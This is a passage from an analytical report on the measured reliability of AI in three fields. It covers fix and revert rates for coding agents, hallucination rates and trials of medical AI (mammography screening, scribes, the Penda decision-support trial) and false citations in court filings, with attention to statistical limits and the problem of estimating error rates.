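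The study is well designed, but its tool for identifying commits that introduced bugs is inaccurate. In an earlier evaluation, the version of SZZ used in the study had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, meaning that 61% of the commits it flagged had not introduced bugs and it missed a third of those that had. Such errors make two groups look more alike than they are. If 10% of the changes in one group and 15% in the other introduced bugs, a tool with that accuracy would flag about 20% and 23%. The relative difference would shrink from one half to about an eighth, and with the sample split into four stages it would usually fail to reach significance. The study is evidence against a large excess of bugs in agent code, but it cannot rule out an excess of the size that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

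### Agent work that pull requests don't show

AIDev contains only labelled pull requests, so it misses the work of many developers who use an agent on their own machine and commit the result directly. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents in commits, account names and configuration files. They found 850,157 commits from Claude Code and 843 from Codex, whereas AIDev has 5,137 pull requests from Claude Code and 814,522 from Codex. Over the period that AIDev covers, pull-request data missed 79% of the repositories where commits showed that Claude Code had been used.

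The missing work also differs in kind. Devin's work can be tracked through both pull requests and commits, and new features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its classified commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A revert rate for Claude Code based on 267 merged pull requests is therefore a poor guide to the much larger amount of work people do with it in other ways.

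Khosravani and Mockus also calculated revert rates for commits. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, another coding agent, the rates were 0.17% and 0.90%. OpenHands had a higher revert rate than people, at 1.38% against 1.03%. All the human rates are far below Kraishan's 11.5%. Some of the gap is because a pull request is usually bigger than a commit, and some is probably because Kraishan counted any revert to the same file.

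The census also includes a simplified version of the bug-origin test. When a person fixed a bug, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code a third as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. This is weaker evidence of quality than it may appear, because the test counts only fixes that people made. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that Claude Code made 69.6% of the verified fixes to its own merged pull requests. If agents make a similar share of the fixes to code they commit directly, the test leaves out most repairs to agent code.

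### Security flaws, running costs and outages

Security flaws can stay hidden for years, so researchers mostly search the code for warning signs. Kraishan looked for patterns such as passwords written into the code and found at least one in 2.9% of agent pull requests, compared with 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, almost ten times as many as the typical human one, so there was more code in which a pattern could appear. These patterns are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and searching for them will not find a missing permission check.

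In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that inspects code without executing it, before and after 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests by AI agents. About 16% of the pull requests introduced at least one new issue. Most issues concerned maintainability, such as repeated text or needlessly complicated functions. SonarQube also reported 48 bugs, nearly half of them calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, and 83 pieces of security-sensitive code for a person to inspect, but no vulnerabilities. The study had no human pull requests for comparison, so reviewers can use these figures to decide what to check, but not to judge whether agents are worse than people.

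Some problems in AI-generated code never lead to a fix or a revert. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, studied 3.52 million code changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. Google records which characters come from an AI tool as developers write, so the researchers did not have to guess which code was AI-generated. They associate AI-generated C++ code with 5% to 8% more use of computing resources, partly because it copied data unnecessarily and used loops where an optimised library function was available. Code like this passes its tests and gives the right answer, so a record based only on reverts would count it as a success. Feedback that named the typical problems reduced the targeted warnings by 11.1%.

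None of these studies counts production outages, in which a fault takes a working service down. He et al. state that their measures miss defects and incidents. To calculate an outage rate, a company would have to trace each outage to the change that caused it, know whether AI wrote that change, and divide the number of outages by the number of changes it put into service. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) collected 914 commits described in their messages as fixing a problem associated with AI-generated code. The collection helps reviewers learn what to look for, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it doesn't include the total number of changes.

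### Which coding tasks have a usable record

The public record is most useful for small, routine changes to well-tested open-source projects: documentation, dependency updates, tests and build scripts. Agents do these jobs often, automated checks catch many mistakes within minutes, and a bad change is easy to undo. But researchers have published only merge rates by task, not how often the merged changes later needed fixing, so the evidence that routine changes fail less often after merging is indirect. Maintainers also became less willing to merge agents' test and dependency changes as projects went on.

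A high merge rate alone does not justify relying on an agent. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, changes to licences and to the handling of access credentials had some of the highest merge rates but were also the rarest tasks. A mistake in either could be expensive and might go unnoticed for months. There is similarly little evidence for security-critical code, performance and service outages, however many pull requests an agent has had merged.

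The fix rate for the routine tasks can be used in the cost rule. Suppose 4% of an agent's merged changes will need a fix, reviewing each change takes 15 minutes, and reviewers catch half of the faults. Review is then worthwhile if a fault does harm equivalent to more than 15/(0.04 × 0.5) = 750 minutes, or 12.5 hours, of work. A wrong sentence in a help page does far less harm than that, while a wrong charge to customers' cards could do much more.

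The 4% rate covers only changes that passed whatever checks the project made. If reviewers had been rejecting the worst changes, the rate would rise once they stopped. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project and for the same number of files, an agent pull request that took ten times as many commits to complete had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. This suggests that a team could merge the agent's changes that took few commits without review and read the ones that took many.

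All the AIDev figures also describe agents from 2025, so a team using a current agent would do better to build its own record. It could label each change by author and task, follow it for 90 days, and have someone confirm which later fixes repaired it. Distinguishing a 3.7% fix rate from a 2.3% one takes about 2,500 merged changes of each kind, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month by April 2026, so 60 such developers would open about that many in a month.

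Human-written changes for comparison are harder to find. About 90% of that company's pull requests carried the AI label by then, so the same 60 developers would need most of a year to write 2,500 without AI. Those changes would also be unrepresentative, because they would come from jobs for which developers still chose not to use AI. Companies that want a human baseline for their own code should use their logs from before they adopted AI and account for changes in the codebase since then.

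## Medicine: test scores, trials and errors in clinics

Software projects log most of their corrections, but hospitals have no comparable record. If an AI-written note leaves out a symptom, nothing in the file shows the omission, and if the patient gets worse, that might have happened anyway. Researchers therefore have to search for medical errors, and they have searched much more thoroughly in some tasks than in others.

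### Reading scans

AI systems can read scans well in tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite a study in which AI alone read chest X-rays better than radiologists working with or without its help. A hospital can't tell from such a test what would happen if it adopted the AI, because that depends on which scans people still read and how they respond to the software's suggestions.

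The MASAI trial in Sweden measured this for breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

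The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its rate was no more than 20% higher, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just inside that limit. So the trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse, but not that it is better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced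 breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, confirming a drop from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women would take about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as the trial had.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but it may partly reflect cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared over the following two years. Some of the other 65 may be dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, and two years of follow-up can't distinguish these from the harmless ones.

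The trial assigned women to the two kinds of screening at random, so the groups had nearly the same ages, risks and follow-up. The researchers did not need to adjust for differences between groups, as Waymo's researchers did for busy districts, and the trial included its own human baseline. Randomisation also limits the error from an imperfect reference standard, since a follow-up procedure that misses some cancers should miss about the same share in both groups.

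The main drawback is the delay. The last women joined in December 2022 and the results came out in early 2026, so the record describes software at least four years old. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* calls MASAI the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

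### Writing notes

AI scribes listen to a medical visit and draft the clinician's note. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use Epic's patient-record software had adopted an AI scribe.

One of the largest tests of their accuracy is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), co-written by Dominic Pimenta of the London company Tortus AI. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Hallucinations here are clinical statements with no basis in the source, and 44% of them could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care.

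These percentages look small partly because they are measured per sentence. If each note has 20 sentences and hallucinations occur independently, about 26% of notes (1 − 0.9853^20) would contain at least one hallucination, and about 12% would contain one that could affect care. If hallucinations cluster in a few difficult visits, fewer notes would be affected.

Hospitals have mostly measured effects of AI scribes other than the accuracy of their notes. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies published from 2023 to 2026, only 4 of which were randomised trials. Clinicians' satisfaction was consistently high, but few studies formally audited the notes, and almost none graded how harmful the errors could be. Researchers who did audit the notes found substantial error rates and frequent omissions. A later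 study at several health systems, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, measured clinicians' time and the number of visits. Doctors may be satisfied with a scribe because it saves them time, and never learn that a note left something out.

Hospitals can still use their own tests to limit what they use a tool for. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for Taiwanese hospitals in which a language model sometimes reported an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Nurses had to confirm every note, but the developers still considered the risk unacceptable. They now display vital signs directly from the record and use the model to summarise radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

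### Summarising records

A reviewer can check a scribe's note against a recording of one visit. Checking a summary of a hospital stay can mean searching through everything staff wrote during it, so researchers often automate the work. Bodanki and colleagues did so when they evaluated a summary tool built into Epic's software at a seven-hospital health system. Their study is the source of the widely reported finding that a hospital AI tool hallucinates 12% of the time.

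The 12% is a share of facts, not of summaries. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 single facts, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. On average, each summary contained about 60 facts, and the detector flagged about 7 of them.

The detector's accuracy is uncertain. The researchers validated it on 295 facts from five summaries, where it agreed with physicians 96.95% of the time. But if 12% of facts are false, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with physicians 88% of the time. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine facts, or 3%. If all nine were false alarms and the same pattern held in other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9%, but five summaries are too few to show whether it did. Gao and colleagues at Duke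 University tested another tool for searching patient records and found that the records supported most of the claims an automated judge had flagged as errors.

The 12% figure also doesn't count omissions. The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Many of the other notes may have been repetitive, but the summaries would miss anything recorded only there. When the researchers generated summaries a second time, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who has checked one version can't assume that the next will be right. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed were comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

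Other studies measure how many summaries contain an error. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that 42% of 100 summaries by GPT-4 contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something clinically relevant, and only 33% had no errors. These rates are not directly comparable with the 12% figure, because a summary with 60 facts has many chances to contain at least one error. Most of the errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but three could have caused permanent harm or worse.

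Doctors also make mistakes in discharge summaries. At the University of California, San Francisco, 22 physicians compared discharge narratives written by doctors and by a language model for 100 hospital stays. Two reviewers read each narrative without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written it (*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 2025). The average harm scores were 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the doctors, both low (Williams, 2024). *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that reviewers in a Dutch hospital rated most of 292 pairs of summaries as equivalent, but that both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.

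All these comparisons involve models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have closed the gap. The comparisons also assess drafts, which a physician can correct before signing the summary that goes to the patient's next doctor, but physicians miss many of the errors in AI drafts.

In a recent pilot closer to ordinary use, 11 physicians on a 24-bed ward received AI-drafted summaries of their patients' stays every morning for ten weeks (Stanford University, 2026). TechTarget reports a low potential for harm and less burnout among the physicians. Doctors could ignore the drafts, which is a sensible safeguard, but a record of the drafts they chose to use may overstate the tool's reliability.

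Collecting users' comments takes less work than auditing summaries, but the results are hard to interpret. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries positively and 75 (36%) negatively. Some complaints were that summaries were too long or slow to appear, and a physician may give a thumbs-up to a summary with an unnoticed error, so the 36% is not an error rate.

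### Advising clinicians

Medical benchmarks once relied on multiple-choice exam questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead grades free-text answers against criteria written for each case. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does the same with cases from online medical communities and adds new ones every week, so that models are less likely to have seen them. The paper reports 16,702 criteria, drawn from verified physicians' replies to 2,756 cases. A model gains points for advice that matches the physician's reply and loses points for dangerous or contradictory advice.

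OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on LiveMedBench, the highest of 38 models. A model misses points when it gives sound advice that the original doctor didn't mention, so the score isn't the share of its advice that was correct. The comparison also has no score for other doctors answering the same cases. Model rankings can change with the benchmark. GPT-4.1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 48% to 35% on HealthBench but lost by 14% to 17% on LiveMedBench.

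The types of error are more informative. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of each leading model's 100 worst answers. In 35% to 48% of them, the model had ignored or failed to combine details about the patient, such as another illness. In another 22% to 32%, it had applied a guideline too broadly. Hallucinations and missing knowledge each caused at most 8%. GPT-5.2 is about a year old and several newer models outperform it, but clinicians checking AI advice still have good reason to ask first whether the advice suits the patient.

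A model's developer may also report better results than its customers get. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a model from Epic that many hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They used data from about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given a patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, the figure Mondal and Bhardwaj cite, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

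The best field evidence on language models that advise clinicians comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, lead the consultations. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads what they enter during a visit and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Penda and OpenAI studied the tool in 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

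*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of whether patients also did better. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

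The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, 24 patients saw clinicians without the tool and 329 saw clinicians with it. At another, the numbers were 585 and 90. The adjusted figure is fairer, as it is when coding agents and people work on different projects.

In 2,000 visits, however, the odds that expert reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The trial may have been too small to detect a resulting improvement in health. Detecting a drop in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, and more once clustering by clinician is included, but the trial had about 4,700.

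The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Getting clinicians to act on the advice they already receive might therefore help Penda's patients more than improving the advice. But the review covered only cases in which the tool raised an alert, so it didn't measure how many errors the tool missed.

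The trial is also too small to rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but warn that similar numbers of events are not evidence of equal safety. They report that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

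### Advising patients

Chatbots that can produce the right answer can still fail to convey it to users. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search.

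When researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was no worse than these users at choosing what to do, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

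The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Second, users often failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with only 39% of the conditions that users listed afterwards.

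Small differences in wording could lead to very different advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The two usual kinds of test, medical exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. The researchers found almost no correlation between the models' scores on exam questions about the same topics and how well their users did. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their results varied less.

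The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully than someone reading about one. The models tested are also old. Newer ones may ask better questions, which would help with the first problem, but a developer can show this only by testing them with people. Ordinary use yields almost no evidence, because few people report whether a chatbot's advice was right. Sumant Ranji, a diagnosis expert at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses the study in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* and advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care.

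### Why medical errors surface slowly

Treatment outcomes take time to appear, and most patients recover whether or not their treatment was right. Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong treatment to 5% of patients, and the mistake raises their risk of treatment failure from 2% to 6%. The overall failure rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%, and detecting that rise would take about 80,000 patients in each group. Nobody could tell from a single failure what caused it, since patients also get worse because they can't afford a drug, stop taking it or have an illness that no treatment would have cured. Hospital incident systems depend on somebody suspecting an error.

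Researchers avoid the wait by asking physicians to judge the outputs, but physicians disagree. Suppose 2% of AI summaries contain a serious error. A reviewer finds 80% of these errors but also objects to 3% of the sound summaries. The reviewer will report an error rate of

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.5%

Nearly two-thirds of the reported errors will be objections to sound work. If the AI system made no errors, the reviewer would still report an error rate of 3%. Physician review therefore can't show that an error rate is below the rate at which physicians object to sound work.

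One remedy is to have the same reviewers judge both the AI's work and doctors' work without knowing which is which, as in the San Francisco study, so that unfounded objections affect both. Another is to use only cases on which experts agree. Bean and colleagues had three doctors revise each scenario until they were unanimous about what the patient should do. That makes the scoring fair but removes the ambiguous cases, where advice may be hardest to get right.

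AI tools can also add errors to the patient files that reviewers use as a reference standard. Slides from a presentation hosted by the National Academies describe an AI scribe that leaves out a symptom, a physician who signs the note in five seconds, and a later AI summary that presents the note as confirmed history.

### Which tasks have strong evidence

Mammography screening has the strongest evidence. A screening programme like Sweden's can reasonably let AI decide which scans need only one radiologist. In a trial, this cut the reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support using AI without a radiologist, and it provides little evidence about other scans or other software.

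The evidence for using AI to advise clinicians is moderately strong for one tool in one network of clinics. The trial's results make it unlikely that the tool causes a large increase in short-term treatment failure, so Penda has good reason to keep offering it as a second opinion, but not to let it treat patients alone. Prescribing is a separate task, and Utah is testing AI prescription renewals in stages.

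The gap between how widely AI is used and how well its reliability has been shown is largest for notes and summaries. Hospitals produce enough of both to measure error rates within weeks, and they can usually check them against a recording or file they already have. Until a hospital has measured its own tool's error rate, clinicians should keep checking drafts against the source, especially for missing information. The evidence is weakest for advice to patients, who are least able to recognise a mistake and usually have no one to check the advice for them.

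## Law: tests of research tools and false citations in court filings

Anyone with access to a legal database can quickly confirm that a cited case doesn't exist, so people have been able to compile a long public list of AI errors in court filings. But the list mostly covers this one kind of error, and nobody knows how many filings it was drawn from.

### Errors a court can find and errors it may never see

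*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* sorts the citation errors in real filings into five types. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors of each type in excerpts from old appellate briefs and had OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, look for them.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database lookup | 100% |
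| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| The quotation isn't in the case | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | The text, and someone or something able to interpret it | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with official page numbers | 18.2% |

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave them out. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty, far more than in ordinary briefs. A court that wanted to use such a checker would also have to measure how often it flags sound citations.

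Other errors can't be found by looking up citations. A brief may correctly describe every case it cites but omit the most important precedent. A contract clause that fails to cover late delivery does no harm until a delivery is late, perhaps years later, and the parties may then settle without asking who drafted it. Very few tests meet the standard proposed in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), which argues that evaluators should check whether each authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date, and should consider what the answer left out.

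### Tests of legal research tools

Early tests found high error rates. In a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), general chatbots answered questions about federal court cases with hallucination rates ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

Legal publishers were by then selling tools based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the model what it finds. Some advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of such tools. Those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The Stanford researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that didn't support the claim. The figures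 therefore include misread holdings as well as invented cases.

A newer and harder Stanford test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the 50 US states. Its reference standard was a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor compile by hand.

| Tool | Answers correct | "Yes" answers that were right | Real provisions found |
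|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, built at Stanford | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The published error counts imply that "yes" was the right answer to about 40% of the questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would have scored about 60%. Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw's reported many laws that didn't exist, while Lexis's missed most of the laws that did. A lawyer can catch the first kind of error by looking up each reported law, but can catch the second only by repeating the search. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background from its questions, which may have lowered its score.

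The attorneys' survey also had errors. On one question it listed ten states, and STARA found nine of them and five the attorneys had missed. After allowing for such omissions, Afane and colleagues put STARA's accuracy at 92%. They corrected the results only for STARA, their own tool, so the 92% isn't comparable with the 58% and 64%.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, has twice had lawyers and AI tools answer the same questions under the same conditions, which neither Stanford test did. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes the first report, which compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks and found that the tools often did as well or better. The second, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, covered legal research. Large law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers could use any resource except generative AI to answer them. At least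 two evaluators scored each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. The lawyers scored 69% overall and the four AI products 74% to 78%. On accuracy alone, LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) gives 71% for the lawyers, 80% for ChatGPT and 79% to 81% for three specialist products.

This is good evidence that a lawyer's unaided research is not a gold standard, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Lawyers lost marks for omissions in their shorter answers, though fewer of their answers scored zero. Vals AI also reports that the AI products outscored lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. Those figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points, yet the overall scores differ by at most 9. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. vLex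 did, and Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never took part, so the results don't cover the three largest research platforms.

The best current models rarely cite laws that don't exist. *NitiBench+* (2026) had models cite sections of Thai statutes from memory and checked whether those sections exist. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, which by the rule of three puts its rate of invented sections below about 0.05%. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. A much weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, invented 14.9%, and a version of it with extra legal training invented 11.1%. The test covers statutes in one country, whereas US filings rely heavily on case law. A section that exists may also not support the argument it is cited for.

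People who use free chatbots may also get much worse results. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than the best version of the older GPT-4o. At GPT-5.1's rate, if errors are independent, a filing with 15 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one false citation.

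### Charlotin's database of court decisions

The first famous case of false citations generated by AI was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a public database of such decisions. He includes a case if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some rulings by judges who may have used AI themselves. Most entries concern invented cases, but he also records false quotations and misrepresented cases.

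*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. These included 462 from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't many cases "all things considered".

Part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database listed about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves about 944, so Charlotin must have added about 230 of these after 2025 ended. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 500.

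Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 US cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Most entries don't identify the AI tool. Of the 117 entries for lawyers' cases that do, about half mention ChatGPT and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

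Courts have responded by issuing warnings, striking filings, requiring training, imposing fines and suspending lawyers. Vaquill found professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers and orders to pay money in 158. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties. Several judges wrote that the lawyer might have fared better by admitting the problem promptly. Warnings do not always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

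The median gives a rough figure for the cost rule. If a lookup costs 2 dollars and always exposes an invented case, and each invented case costs the filer 3,000 dollars, checking saves money if more than 1 in 1,500 citations is invented. GPT-5.1's rate in the test by Liu and colleagues was about 100 times that threshold. Claude Fable 5.2's rate on Thai statutes was below it, at about 1 in 5,000. But a suspension or a lost client would cost a lawyer far more than 3,000 dollars, so most lawyers should still look up every case.

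Checking whether a cited case exists won't fix the argument that relies on it, though. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a Delaware dispute in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A federal court in Oregon called it a cover-up when a lawyer deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or misstatements. Courts need more time to find these, so a fall in the number of recorded cases could partly reflect a shift towards errors that are harder to detect.

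### Why the count gives no error rate

Let N be the number of AI-assisted filings in a year, a the share of drafts that contain a false citation, and d the share of those that the filer catches and corrects. Let s be the share of the remaining faulty filings that a court notices and writes about, and that Charlotin then finds. The number of listed cases is

N × a × (1 − d) × s

A lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it never appears in the database, so each entry reflects both an AI error and a failure to check for it. The database therefore shows only the combined result and can't show how often AI tools invent cases. It also can't show how often false citations reach a court.

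The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the database lists 1,000 cases from one year. The table shows the share of AI-assisted filings that would contain a false citation for different assumed values of N and s.

| AI-assisted filings | Half of faulty filings listed | One in 20 listed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 20% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |

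The same 1,000 cases are consistent with an error rate of 1 in 5 or 1 in 5,000. The drafts would have had a higher error rate than the filings, because filers catch some false citations before filing. For example, if 0.2% of filings contained a false citation and filers had caught 80% of the faulty drafts, 1% of the drafts would have contained one.

Researchers have tried to estimate N by running AI detectors on complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) sampled 1,600 federal complaints and found that the share with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers only self-represented plaintiffs in two broad categories of federal case. It estimates that 13.9% of their complaints not written on a standard form were consistent with AI drafting, after subtracting the share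 flagged before generative AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026.

The Stanford researchers also found that a single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* adds that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often, and cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Even with a perfect detector, these studies would not be a good measure of false citations, because complaints mainly set out facts and usually cite few cases. False citations are more likely in motions and briefs, which the studies did not sample.

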